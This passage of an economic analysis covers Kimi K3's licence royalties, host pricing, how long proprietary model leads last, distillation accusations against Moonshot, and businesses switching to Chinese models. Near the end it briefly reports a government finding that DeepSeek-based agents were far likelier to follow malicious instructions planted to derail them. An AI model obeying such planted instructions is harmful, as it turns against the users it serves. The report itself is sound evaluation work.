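The licence doesn't set a price for the separate agreement. On 26 August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds. The talks were at an early stage, according to three people familiar with them. The parties had not agreed on how to split the revenue, who would have access to data, or how to audit token use. Auditing is a problem because the cloud companies would run K3 on their own machines, where Moonshot can't count the tokens. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller clouds, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International had announced one in July.

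The talks with Amazon seem to have succeeded, since DoNews reported a revenue-sharing deal in September. The percentage does not appear to be public. No agreement with Microsoft or Google seems to have been reported by early December.

A royalty raises the lowest price a host can afford. If a host charges *p* and pays Moonshot a share *r*, it keeps *p*(1 − *r*). It breaks even when this equals its serving cost *c*, so the break-even price is:

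*p* = *c* / (1 − *r*)

If serving costs $7, a host that pays no royalty can charge as little as $7. To break even, it must charge $7.78 at a 10% royalty, $8.75 at 20%, and $10.00 at 30%. The full 30% royalty raises the minimum price by 43%.

Even if every host pays the 30% royalty, hosts still gain customers by undercutting each other, and competition would push their price towards $10 instead of $7. The royalty therefore raises the ceiling on prices but doesn't remove it. Moonshot could restrict competition more effectively by refusing agreements to hosts that discount, or by setting a minimum price in its agreements. Nothing in the reported terms suggests that it has done either.

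Moonshot has reasons to want other companies to host K3 without discounting it. A host that charged Moonshot's own output price of $15 per million tokens and paid Moonshot 30% would pass on $4.50, which Moonshot would earn without needing any chips. That income is attractive to a company so short of chips that it stopped accepting new subscribers for a time after the launch, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (roughly "Moonshot secretly files with the Hong Kong exchange and formally starts its IPO", 2026). If the host charges $9.60, Moonshot receives only $2.88 and may also lose some of its own customers.

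### What hosts charge

On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to competing hosts. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 for input and $15 for output. The licence may have prevented price competition, or the hosts may have copied Moonshot's prices on the first day because they knew of no others.

The November prices support the second explanation. On 25 November, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for K3 showed 28 offers from 19 hosts, some of which sold a faster version at a higher price. Ten offers were still priced at $3 for input and $15 for output. Six were cheaper for both. Eight were cheaper for fresh input but the same price or more expensive for output, and four were more expensive for both.

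The largest discounts were on fresh input. Nine offers priced it between 15 and 45 cents, compared with Moonshot's $3, and some of these hosts charged almost the same for fresh input as for cached input. Those prices are close to the estimated serving cost of 17 cents, so competition on fresh input has worked much as it does in Bertrand's model. Output prices have fallen less, and the lowest is $9.50.

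Hosts also discount work that can wait. Doubleword, which specialises in such work, charges Moonshot's prices for immediate answers and half as much for answers within 24 hours. The table compares the cost of the same coding job across several K3 offers, with 90% of the input cached. It also includes K3.1 Pro, using the 20-cent price for cached input that Solvimon gives for its faster version.

| Offer | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost of coding job |
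|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3, cheapest host for this job | $0.28 | $0.13 | $9.60 | $0.67 |
| K3, second-cheapest host | $0.18 | $0.18 | $11.01 | $0.80 |
| K3, Doubleword, within 24 hours | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 | $0.87 |
| K3, host with the lowest output price | $1.85 | $0.19 | $9.50 | $1.08 |
| K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $1.16 |
| K3, Moonshot | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.74 |
| K3, most expensive hosts | $4.50 | $0.45 | $22.50 | $2.61 |

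The cheapest host charges 61% less than Moonshot. Unless it sells at a loss to attract customers, its serving cost for the job is at most 67 cents, or 47 cents if it pays Moonshot 30% of its revenue. A large, efficient host may have lower costs.

Most customers don't pay the lowest price. OpenRouter publishes each offer's share of K3 tokens and the average price that offer's customers paid after caching. Weighting those prices by share gives an average of about 40 cents per million input tokens and $14.50 per million output tokens. At these averages the coding job costs $1.38, only a fifth less than at Moonshot's own prices. The ten offers priced at $3 for input and $15 for output had 34% of the tokens.

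That share was down from the 45% OpenRouter showed a week earlier, on 18 November. Over that week, the share of the nine offers with very cheap fresh input rose from 48% to 59%, although hardly any prices changed. One week is a short period, and part of the shift may come from OpenRouter's software, which by default chooses a host by price and speed. Customers who buy directly from a host or through a large cloud may compare prices less often.

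### Why prices haven't converged

Hosts running the same weights differ in speed and availability. The host with the lowest output price generated 22 tokens per second, took ten seconds to begin, and had 0.3% of the traffic. The cheapest host for the coding job charged ten cents more per million output tokens, generated 111 tokens per second, and had 14.4% of the traffic, the largest share of any offer. One host that charged Moonshot's full price generated 150 tokens per second. Another charged 10% more than Moonshot and was available only 77% of the time.

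Contract terms also vary. Databricks, a data company that sells access to Kimi models, forbids customers from using the models or their output to build competing AI systems. The K3 licence has no such ban, so a customer who wants to train a competing model on K3's output can't treat access through Databricks as equivalent to access under the K3 licence alone, even at the same price.

The licence may also limit how far discounting spreads. A host with revenue under $20 million a year needs no agreement and pays no royalty, so it can undercut larger competitors with the same serving costs. If it wins enough customers to pass that threshold, it has to negotiate with Moonshot. Fifty hosts below the threshold could together sell less than $1 billion of K3 a year. OpenRouter doesn't show which hosts pay a royalty, so the low prices could come from small exempt firms, larger ones with favourable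 deals, or both.

Hosts also have to wait for the weights of each new model. Moonshot was the only company offering K3 for eleven days, and it promised to release the weights of K3.1 Pro within twelve days of its launch, according to Solvimon. Competition between hosts can't lower the price of Moonshot's newest model before the weights are released, when interest in it may be highest.

### Which model sets the ceiling

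Under a permissive licence, hosts can undercut the maker without its agreement and without sharing revenue with it. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 have such licences. An outside host sold the older DeepSeek model in The Economist's example for a third less than DeepSeek did. K2.6, with its simple display rule, is the closest comparison for K3 because Moonshot made both. In June, OpenRouter's *Kimi K2.6* page listed it at $0.68 for input and $3.41 for output, 28% and 15% below Moonshot's own prices.

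By November K3's cheapest hosts were undercutting Moonshot by more than that. The stricter licence therefore didn't prevent undercutting, although prices might have fallen faster or more widely without it. K3.1 Pro complicates the comparison, because once Moonshot sold a better model for a third less, hosts had to cut their K3 prices or lose customers to it, regardless of the licence. Seven of the K3 offers on OpenRouter now cost less than K3.1 Pro for the coding job.

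Permissive licences may become less common among the strongest Chinese models. Reuters reports that Alibaba is also seeking revenue-sharing agreements with major users of its new open model. If other labs do the same, hosts will have fewer strong models to sell without paying a royalty.

The price ceiling depends on the work, because open-weight models differ in ability. For work that DeepSeek V4 Pro can do, the coding job costs about 25 cents at DeepSeek's own off-peak prices, with cached input at 2.2 cents per million tokens, and any host that can serve the model for less is free to charge less. For harder work that needs K3, the ceiling is between 67 cents and $1.74, depending on how carefully the buyer shops and what kind of service they need.

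If cached input costs a tenth of fresh input, the job costs $1.16 on GPT-6.2 Sol, within the range that K3's hosts charge. On Claude Fable 5.2 it costs $4.64, nearly seven times as much as on the cheapest K3 host. Assuming both models use the same number of tokens, a buyer who could switch to that host should pay for Fable 5.2 only if its result is worth at least $3.97 more per job.

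## Why some buyers keep paying for the strongest model

For some buyers, a better result is easily worth an extra $3.97 per job, which is the main objection to the argument that cheap Chinese open-weight models squeeze US labs' margins. Competition pushes the prices of identical products together, but a better product can keep a higher price for as long as it stays better.

### Prices of unequal products

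Economists call products vertically differentiated if every buyer would choose the same one at equal prices. In Avner Shaked and John Sutton's 1982 model of competition between such products, each firm chooses a quality and then a price, and richer buyers will pay more for quality. Bertrand competition would leave two firms with the same quality no profit, so they choose different qualities. The firm with the better product charges more, and both make a profit.

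As a simplified example, suppose a finished job from the best model is worth between $0 and $100, depending on the buyer, with every value equally common. The second-best model's work is worth half as much to each buyer, and serving either model costs nothing. If two competing companies each sell one of the models, the best model's price settles at $28.57 and the second-best's at $7.14. If many hosts sell the second-best model, as they do with K3, its price falls to zero and the leader earns the most by charging $25.

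If the second model, sold by many hosts, improves until its work is worth 90% as much as the leader's, the leader's best price drops from $25 to $5. In this example, competition among hosts lowers the leader's price by an eighth, and the narrower quality gap lowers the remaining price by four-fifths. The leader's pricing power therefore depends much more on how far ahead it is than on whether the follower's weights are open.

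Which model is best depends on the task. Developers preferred K3's web pages to Fable 5's in Arena's test, so some buyers would choose K3 even if both models cost the same.

### When the better model is worth its price

A buyer who gets one attempt at a task should pay for the better model if:

extra probability of success × value of a success > extra cost

In Artificial Analysis's July tests, Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task and K3 cost $0.94, a difference of $1.81. If Fable 5 succeeds 90% of the time and K3 88%, the extra probability is 0.02. Fable 5 is then the better choice if a success is worth more than $1.81 / 0.02, or about $90. The threshold changes quickly with the size of the advantage:

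| Fable 5's advantage in success rate | Value of a success at which it pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $1,810 |
| 1 point | $181 |
| 2 points | $90.50 |
| 5 points | $36.20 |
| 20 points | $9.05 |

Many professional tasks are worth more than $90. When a failure would also do damage, avoiding the cost of that damage adds to the value of a success. If bad code costs $5,000 to fix, Fable 5 pays for itself by preventing one such failure in about 2,760 tasks.

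Paying more for Fable 5 is harder to justify for routine work. Sorting a customer's email takes far fewer tokens than a benchmark task. If it costs a hundredth as much on each model, Fable 5 costs 1.8 cents more per email. Both models will sort nearly every email correctly, and if Fable 5's advantage is only a tenth of a percentage point, a correctly sorted email would have to be worth more than $18 to justify the extra cost.

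The rule changes if the buyer can check results and try again. At the same success rates, K3 costs an average of $1.07 in tokens per success and Fable 5 costs $3.06. Fable 5 becomes cheaper only if checking each attempt costs more than about $79. The cheaper model therefore suits work that software can test, even when the work is valuable. The strongest model has the advantage where only an expensive expert can spot a mistake, or where nobody will notice it in time.

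Buyers who choose OpenAI also pay a much smaller premium. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol cost only ten cents more per task than K3, so a two-point advantage would cover the difference on any task worth more than $5.

Few buyers can measure small differences in success rate between models. To have an 80% chance of telling a 90% success rate from an 88% one, a buyer would need to run about 3,800 tasks on each model, which would cost about $14,000 in tokens. Most have to rely on published tests, reputation and their own impressions.

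Users' impressions often favour the American models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) gave K3 a higher combined score than Fable 5 on a set of coding, research and office benchmarks, but their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable 5 for its daily work. One reason they give is that Anthropic has built better products around its model. The other is that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work, partly because labs can train on tasks that closely resemble public tests.

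*I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) describes a programmer who kept Anthropic's coding tool but sent 115 requests to K3 through OpenRouter, for a total of $7.18. The same tokens would have cost about $11.96 on Opus 4.8 and $23.92 on Fable 5. K3 worked well enough that the programmer forgot about the switch, but Opus handled ambiguity better and was less likely to do things nobody had asked for. The programmer would give K3 routine code clean-up and Opus difficult design decisions. At $100 an hour for a programmer's time, Opus makes up the price difference if it saves about three minutes over the whole session, and Fable 5 if it saves about ten.

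This was one person's experience, not a controlled comparison, but others expect a similar division. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation. Another Interconnects AI post argues that the market for the strongest models might survive this because each new proprietary model can do valuable tasks that no earlier model could, so open models are always catching up.

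### How long a lead lasts

A lab can charge extra for a model's quality only until a cheaper model matches it. Several groups' estimates of how long that takes range from two to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of this lag. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, then finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. It was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first proprietary model to reach that level. The best proprietary model, Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

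The size of the gap depends on the day it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could buy it from Moonshot, and 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights. The gap grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

Using its own index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the proprietary frontier by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. The scores are uncertain, however, and Epoch AI's range for K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap. According to *Open-weight models*,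 the four-month estimate dates from May, before K3, and an estimate from October 2025 was about three months.

The gap is longer in some kinds of work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's approach to a separate index of cybersecurity ability. In October, the top open-weight model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the proprietary frontier of six to seven months earlier. AISI, a British government institute, runs its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

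Open-weight models also tend to look closer to closed models on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those with private questions. K3.1 Pro's standing also varies by test. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported an Artificial Analysis score of 55 on launch day, two points above Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis's current, harder index, K3.1 Pro appears to be four points behind.

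A buyer whose work resembles the public benchmarks can expect an open-weight substitute for today's best model in about three months. A buyer who needs the best model for security work may have to wait more than half a year for one, so the model's maker can charge extra for longer.

### What lengthens or shortens the lead

American labs can keep charging a premium if they release a better model before customers leave the old one. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, down from every 120 days in the preceding period. K3's 95-day lag leaves time for nearly two releases. Each model loses its advantage quickly, but the labs can keep selling newer ones at a high price as long as they can afford to develop them.

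Chinese labs are also catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to match the first proprietary model of each era has halved every time. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era in 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). The trend rests on only three eras, and the result depends on which proprietary model is used as the starting point. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the study's tests.

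The same history gives the American labs some reason for optimism. The gap widened at the start of each era, when one lab found a new method the others didn't yet understand, and closed as they worked it out. Another advance of that kind would restore the premium for a while.

Rules and safety checks can shorten the time a lab has to sell its strongest model before competitors catch up. Semafor reported in July that the US government was asking labs to hold new models back for a month while it checked them for security risks. In June, the government had placed an export restriction on Claude Fable 5. Lambert (2026) described the restriction as effectively a ban in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while people were still reacting to the news.

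Vetting a new model for a month before release can shorten an American lab's market lead, depending on how Chinese labs catch up. Suppose a Chinese lab working independently would match the model four months after it was finished. The American lab would then have three months to sell it without an equal. But if the Chinese lab needs to learn from the model's outputs, it can't start until the release, so vetting delays both labs and the market lead stays the same.

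Labs also hold models back for their own tests. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5, a closely related model. Estimates based on release dates therefore understate how far ahead American labs are in private, though a lab can't charge customers for a model it hasn't released.

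### The distillation dispute

Anthropic says that Chinese labs have caught up partly by distillation, training their models on the outputs of its model Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the labs used resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts, so banning one account made little difference. The labs sent huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at particular skills. They used some of the answers as examples for a model to imitate and turned others into practice tasks.

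Anthropic attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. It said Moonshot had concentrated on coding, tool use and vision, and had later tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers. Anthropic traced the requests to Moonshot by matching their metadata to public profiles of senior staff. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

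The dispute reached K3 in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no evidence for the accusation.

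After a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic, Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (roughly "White House official accuses Kimi of copying Anthropic, Kimi employee hits back"). Axios, however, dates Fable 5's arrival to June. Xia's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable 5's outputs, but it doesn't rule out their use in the last stage of training, which can be short.

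In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude, mostly to Opus models, over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It said Moonshot showed Claude's answers to the customers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot declined to comment, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (roughly "Kimi accused of having Claude answer for it, raising doubts about China's AI independence"; 林, 2026). If the accusation is true, some customers who were impressed by Kimi were judging Claude's answers. The rerouting wouldn't affect tests that outsiders run on the published weights.

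ThePrint reported that Anthropic also attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos class of models.

Anthropic's technical details make it plausible that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs. But Anthropic is a competitor, outsiders can't inspect its logs, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved K3. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, 3.4 million exchanges come to about 7 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, on 18 trillion tokens, more than two thousand times as many. Claude's answers could therefore have supplied only a tiny part of K3's general knowledge, but they could still have mattered a good deal for coding and tool use, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model how to approach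 a task.

Distillation may explain much of the catching up that threatens the strongest models' price premium. If so, that threat is limited, because a lab that relies on a rival's outputs has to wait for each new model and would fall further behind if the rival cut off its access.

### Keeping the best models private

The surest way to prevent distillation is not to sell the model. Semafor has proposed that labs keep their best models for their own software businesses, which would also avoid the security concerns about releasing them.

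A lab that kept a model for its own products would give up sales in exchange for a longer lead. Suppose it could earn $100 million a month by selling the model for the three months before rivals matched it, for a total of $300 million. If secrecy doubled the lead to six months, the lab's own products would have to earn an extra $50 million a month from the model to do as well. That might be possible in software, where labs already have successful products. It would be harder in industries where the lab has no customers or expertise and currently lets other companies find uses for its model.

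Secrecy might not double the lead, either. Competitors could still use the coding product and collect the code the hidden model writes, though not its reasoning. Labs that don't rely on distillation would catch up just as quickly. If only one American lab withheld its best model, customers who wanted the strongest model could buy from the other.

Products help keep customers, as SemiAnalysis's preference for Fable 5 suggests. Gryc (2026), in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, doubts that this protection will last, because almost anyone can build a rival to Claude Code. The programmer who ran K3 inside Claude Code took business away from Anthropic's models without needing a rival product. A product that worked only with a private model would prevent that, but customers would have to be willing to give up their choice of model.

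OpenAI and Anthropic had not generally adopted Semafor's plan by early December 2026. Both were still selling outside customers models at the top of the public rankings, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, though Raschka notes that they may have stronger models in private. Labs already normally hold a model back for a few months of testing, so a lab could move towards Semafor's plan gradually by using each new model in its own products for longer before selling access to it.

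## Which customers have switched to Chinese models

Many buyers could do part of their work on a cheaper model, but US labs lose sales only when buyers move that work. By late 2026, Chinese models processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter. By one estimate, American businesses as a whole spent only about 4% of their model budgets on open-weight models from any country.

### The OpenRouter rankings

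OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes for its customers. Axios reported that in mid-July 2026 the five most-used models all came from Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. K3 had then been on sale for two days. Cheng reports in *Moonshot AI's IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3* that K3 briefly entered the top ten but had dropped out by late August, when other Chinese models still held six of the top places.

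Most of the top models were small and very cheap, and K3 was neither. In the week to 6 September, the tenth-placed model in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* processed 2.35 trillion tokens. K3 costs about 85 cents per million tokens on the coding job described earlier, so customers would have had to spend about $2 million on it that week for it to reach tenth place. Two of the top ten were free versions. Cheng suggests that a shortage of computing capacity also held K3 back, since Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions in July.

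Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter from 30 November to 6 December were Chinese, with 57.6% of all tokens on the platform. The other three were American, with 9%. *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (roughly "Chinese models top usage for a 32nd week, DeepSeek takes two first places"), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026), gives these figures and reports that one small DeepSeek model processed more tokens than the other nine models in the top ten combined. A Moonshot model, presumably K3.1 Pro, came seventh.

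刘 puts Chinese token usage at 6.4 times American usage, but this compares only models in the top ten. A third of the tokens went to models outside the top ten. If all of those were American, the ratio would be less than 1.4, though Chinese models would still have the majority. By number of requests, four American companies led four Chinese ones, 46.9% to 43.9%. Customers seem to send Chinese models longer jobs, which use more tokens per request.

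### Tokens and revenue

OpenRouter warns that its rankings cover only its own traffic and don't measure users or spending. They leave out subscriptions, direct contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and models that companies run themselves. Developers who use a marketplace to compare models probably care more about price than most buyers do. The rankings also count every token in a prompt, including text that an agent resends at each step, which providers bill at the low cached rate.

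Suppose a cheap model processes 900 billion tokens a week at 10 cents per million, and an expensive model processes 100 billion at $4 per million. The cheap model processes 90% of the tokens but earns $90,000 of the $490,000 in total spending, or 18%. If customers then move half of the expensive model's work to the cheap one, the cheap model earns $5,000 more a week and the expensive one earns $200,000 less. Low revenue for Chinese models is therefore weak evidence that American labs have lost little.

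In the week to 22 November, DeepSeek's top model processed 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, or 31%. But it received only 5.2% of spending on code implementation, which accounts for 16.2% of all spending there, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (roughly "Chinese models first in usage for 30 weeks, DeepSeek on top for five"). Claude Opus 5.5 led the category with 22%, and K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. K3.1 Pro's second place matters more for US margins than DeepSeek's token volume, because Anthropic has built much of its business on coding.

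### What businesses spend

The best-known survey of business spending comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that owns part of Anthropic. For the survey, *2026* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult questioned about 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September. Together they were responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending.

Open-weight models' share of the tokens used by American businesses rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but their share of model spending fell from 6% to 4%, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (roughly "Global business AI spending reaches $176.8 billion, up 100-fold in three years"). The average price of open-weight models had fallen by about two-thirds, to 13 cents per million tokens, compared with 70 cents for proprietary models.

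If businesses had bought all those open-model tokens from proprietary labs at 70 cents, the labs would have earned about 23% more from tokens. This probably overstates their lost sales, because many customers would have used far fewer tokens at more than five times the price.

Chinese models received 89% of the spending on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi models alone received 61%, or about 2.4% of all model spending, though much of that money goes to the companies that host the models rather than to Moonshot. The 61% figure is uncertain. Only some respondents pay for open-weight models, and they control an average of $10 million each, so a few large buyers could change it considerably.

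Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on direct model access rose from 40% to 55% over the same year. An earlier survey by a16z, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of model spending at about 56%. Each firm's survey ranked the company it had invested in first, but the surveys used different measures, and a16z's came before much of Anthropic's growth.

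Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, can see what its customers pay. It counts businesses that pay model-serving platforms, which sell access to many models, including open-weight ones, because it can't identify Chinese models directly. Ramp has an interest in making companies worry about AI costs, and its customers aren't a random sample of American businesses.

In January 2026, 4.5% of the businesses that paid for AI used such platforms. The share was 5.8% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and 6.1% in July, according to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported 6.4% for August. The share rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month both before and after K3's launch, so K3 did not cause a surge in the use of these platforms.

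Ramp notes that the platforms also sell proprietary models, so actual adoption of open-weight models is probably lower. But its measure misses companies that get open-weight models through Amazon or Microsoft or run them on their own machines.

In June, 96.4% of platform customers also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee that month, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that paid for AI. Their median spending rose 21% from May, so they were probably using cheap models to do more with AI rather than to reduce their bills.

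Customer counts can hide large losses, however. Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. If those businesses moved a quarter of their spending elsewhere, the labs would lose a fifth of that revenue, even if every customer kept an account. There was no sign of such a move in October, when token spending rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, though this was slow growth for both.

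Many businesses that wanted to save money chose cheaper American models. Some told Ramp they had made standard models the company-wide default, and much of the growth in tokens over the summer came from models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses also rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone, to 6.3%.

### Companies that switched

Some American companies have cut costs by moving work to Chinese models. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June, after its monthly model bill had grown larger than its payroll. Lindy says the change cut the cost of running models by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) (roughly "Costs down 95%! Big US firms freeload on Chinese AI, but the truth behind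 it is sad").

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and moved routine work, such as code review and summarizing documents, away from OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models. Its AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing. Gordon (2026) reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that the delivery company DoorDash moved "lower-level work" to Kimi. These companies describe their own results, and companies whose switch went badly have less reason to announce it.

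Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, acknowledged in March 2026 that its new model, Composer 2, was based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Cursor had relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were also competing with it through their own coding tools.

Cursor made Composer 2 by training Moonshot's published Kimi weights further on coding. Much of this was reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens the behaviour that led to success. The hosting company Fireworks ran the model during this training, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) (roughly "89% of US companies' open-model bill goes to Chinese AI"). Lee Robinson of Cursor said at the time that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2.

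When a programmer picks Composer 2 over Claude inside Cursor, Anthropic loses a sale, but this hardly shows up in the usual statistics. Ramp would record a payment to Cursor, and OpenRouter would record nothing if the request went straight to Cursor's own model. There is no public figure for how much revenue Anthropic has lost this way.

Few companies can copy Cursor, which has many users and extensive experience with coding tools. Menlo Ventures found that the share of AI developers who train existing models further rose only from 6% to 10% between 2025 and 2026, and that 91% of those who do it rely on outside partners. K3's licence lets companies with enough work to justify the cost train the model further without paying a royalty if they build it into a finished product.

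### How buyers respond to price

Economists have found that buyers respond less to price differences between models than the simplest commoditization argument implies. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng, uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud and gives a preliminary estimate of just above one for the short-run price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 10% price cut raises use by about 11%, so revenue barely changes. If models were interchangeable, a small price cut would win nearly every customer.

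Customers probably respond more strongly to price once they have had time to test alternatives and change their software. Under the standard pricing rule, a profit-maximizing seller's margin on each additional sale equals one divided by the elasticity, so an elasticity of 1.1 implies a margin of 91%. A lab with a lower margin may expect higher prices to drive away more customers later.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue also used OpenRouter data. Proprietary models accounted for about 80% of tokens, even though they cost six times as much as open models on average. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers chose a proprietary model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. Moving that demand to the open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. They estimated that doing the same across the whole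 market would have saved about $25 billion in 2025.

The savings estimate assumes that benchmarks capture everything buyers pay for. Extending the result from OpenRouter to the whole market adds further uncertainty.

In December 2025, the investor Tunguz (2025) also concluded from OpenRouter data that even very large cost differences did not fully shift demand. Only one Chinese model made OpenRouter's top nine in the week of 24 November 2025, but six did a year later. The 2025 studies therefore describe customers who were slow to respond to price, rather than customers with a permanent preference for proprietary models.

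### What holds customers back

The cost of switching matters less to heavy users. Suppose a company with 100 employees could halve its AI bill by spending $20,000 on testing, legal review and software changes. At the median spending in Ramp's June data, it would take more than three years to recover the $20,000. At the median for customers of model-serving platforms, it would take less than two months. At October's median for the top 1% of spenders, $10,200 per employee per month, it would take little more than a day. Heavier users would have more software to change, but their savings grow much faster than the cost of a legal review.

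Switching models takes work because instructions and tools that suit one model may not suit another. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. A company gateway, like the one Coinbase uses to send requests to different models, makes each later switch easier. K3 buyers also have to find a reliable host, since hosts differ in availability.

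Security reviewers have to distinguish between a Chinese model and a Chinese service. Using Moonshot's own service sends data to a company in Beijing. Running the weights on American machines avoids that, but the model itself may still be unsafe. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as agents using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. Buyers can't infer from that result how K3 would perform, so a careful company has to run its own tests.

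Lawyers also have to consider K3's licence and the White House's distillation accusation, because a company that builds on K3 may have to replace it if the US government acts against Moonshot.

The main government restrictions apply to governments' own use. In 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices, and Australia banned it from federal ones. The US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and limited what contractors could use on defence work. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no general US ban on private companies using Chinese models, and many American businesses were openly paying for them. Companies that sell to government still have a reason to avoid Chinese models entirely, since keeping them out of only some projects is extra work.

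### Lower prices without switching

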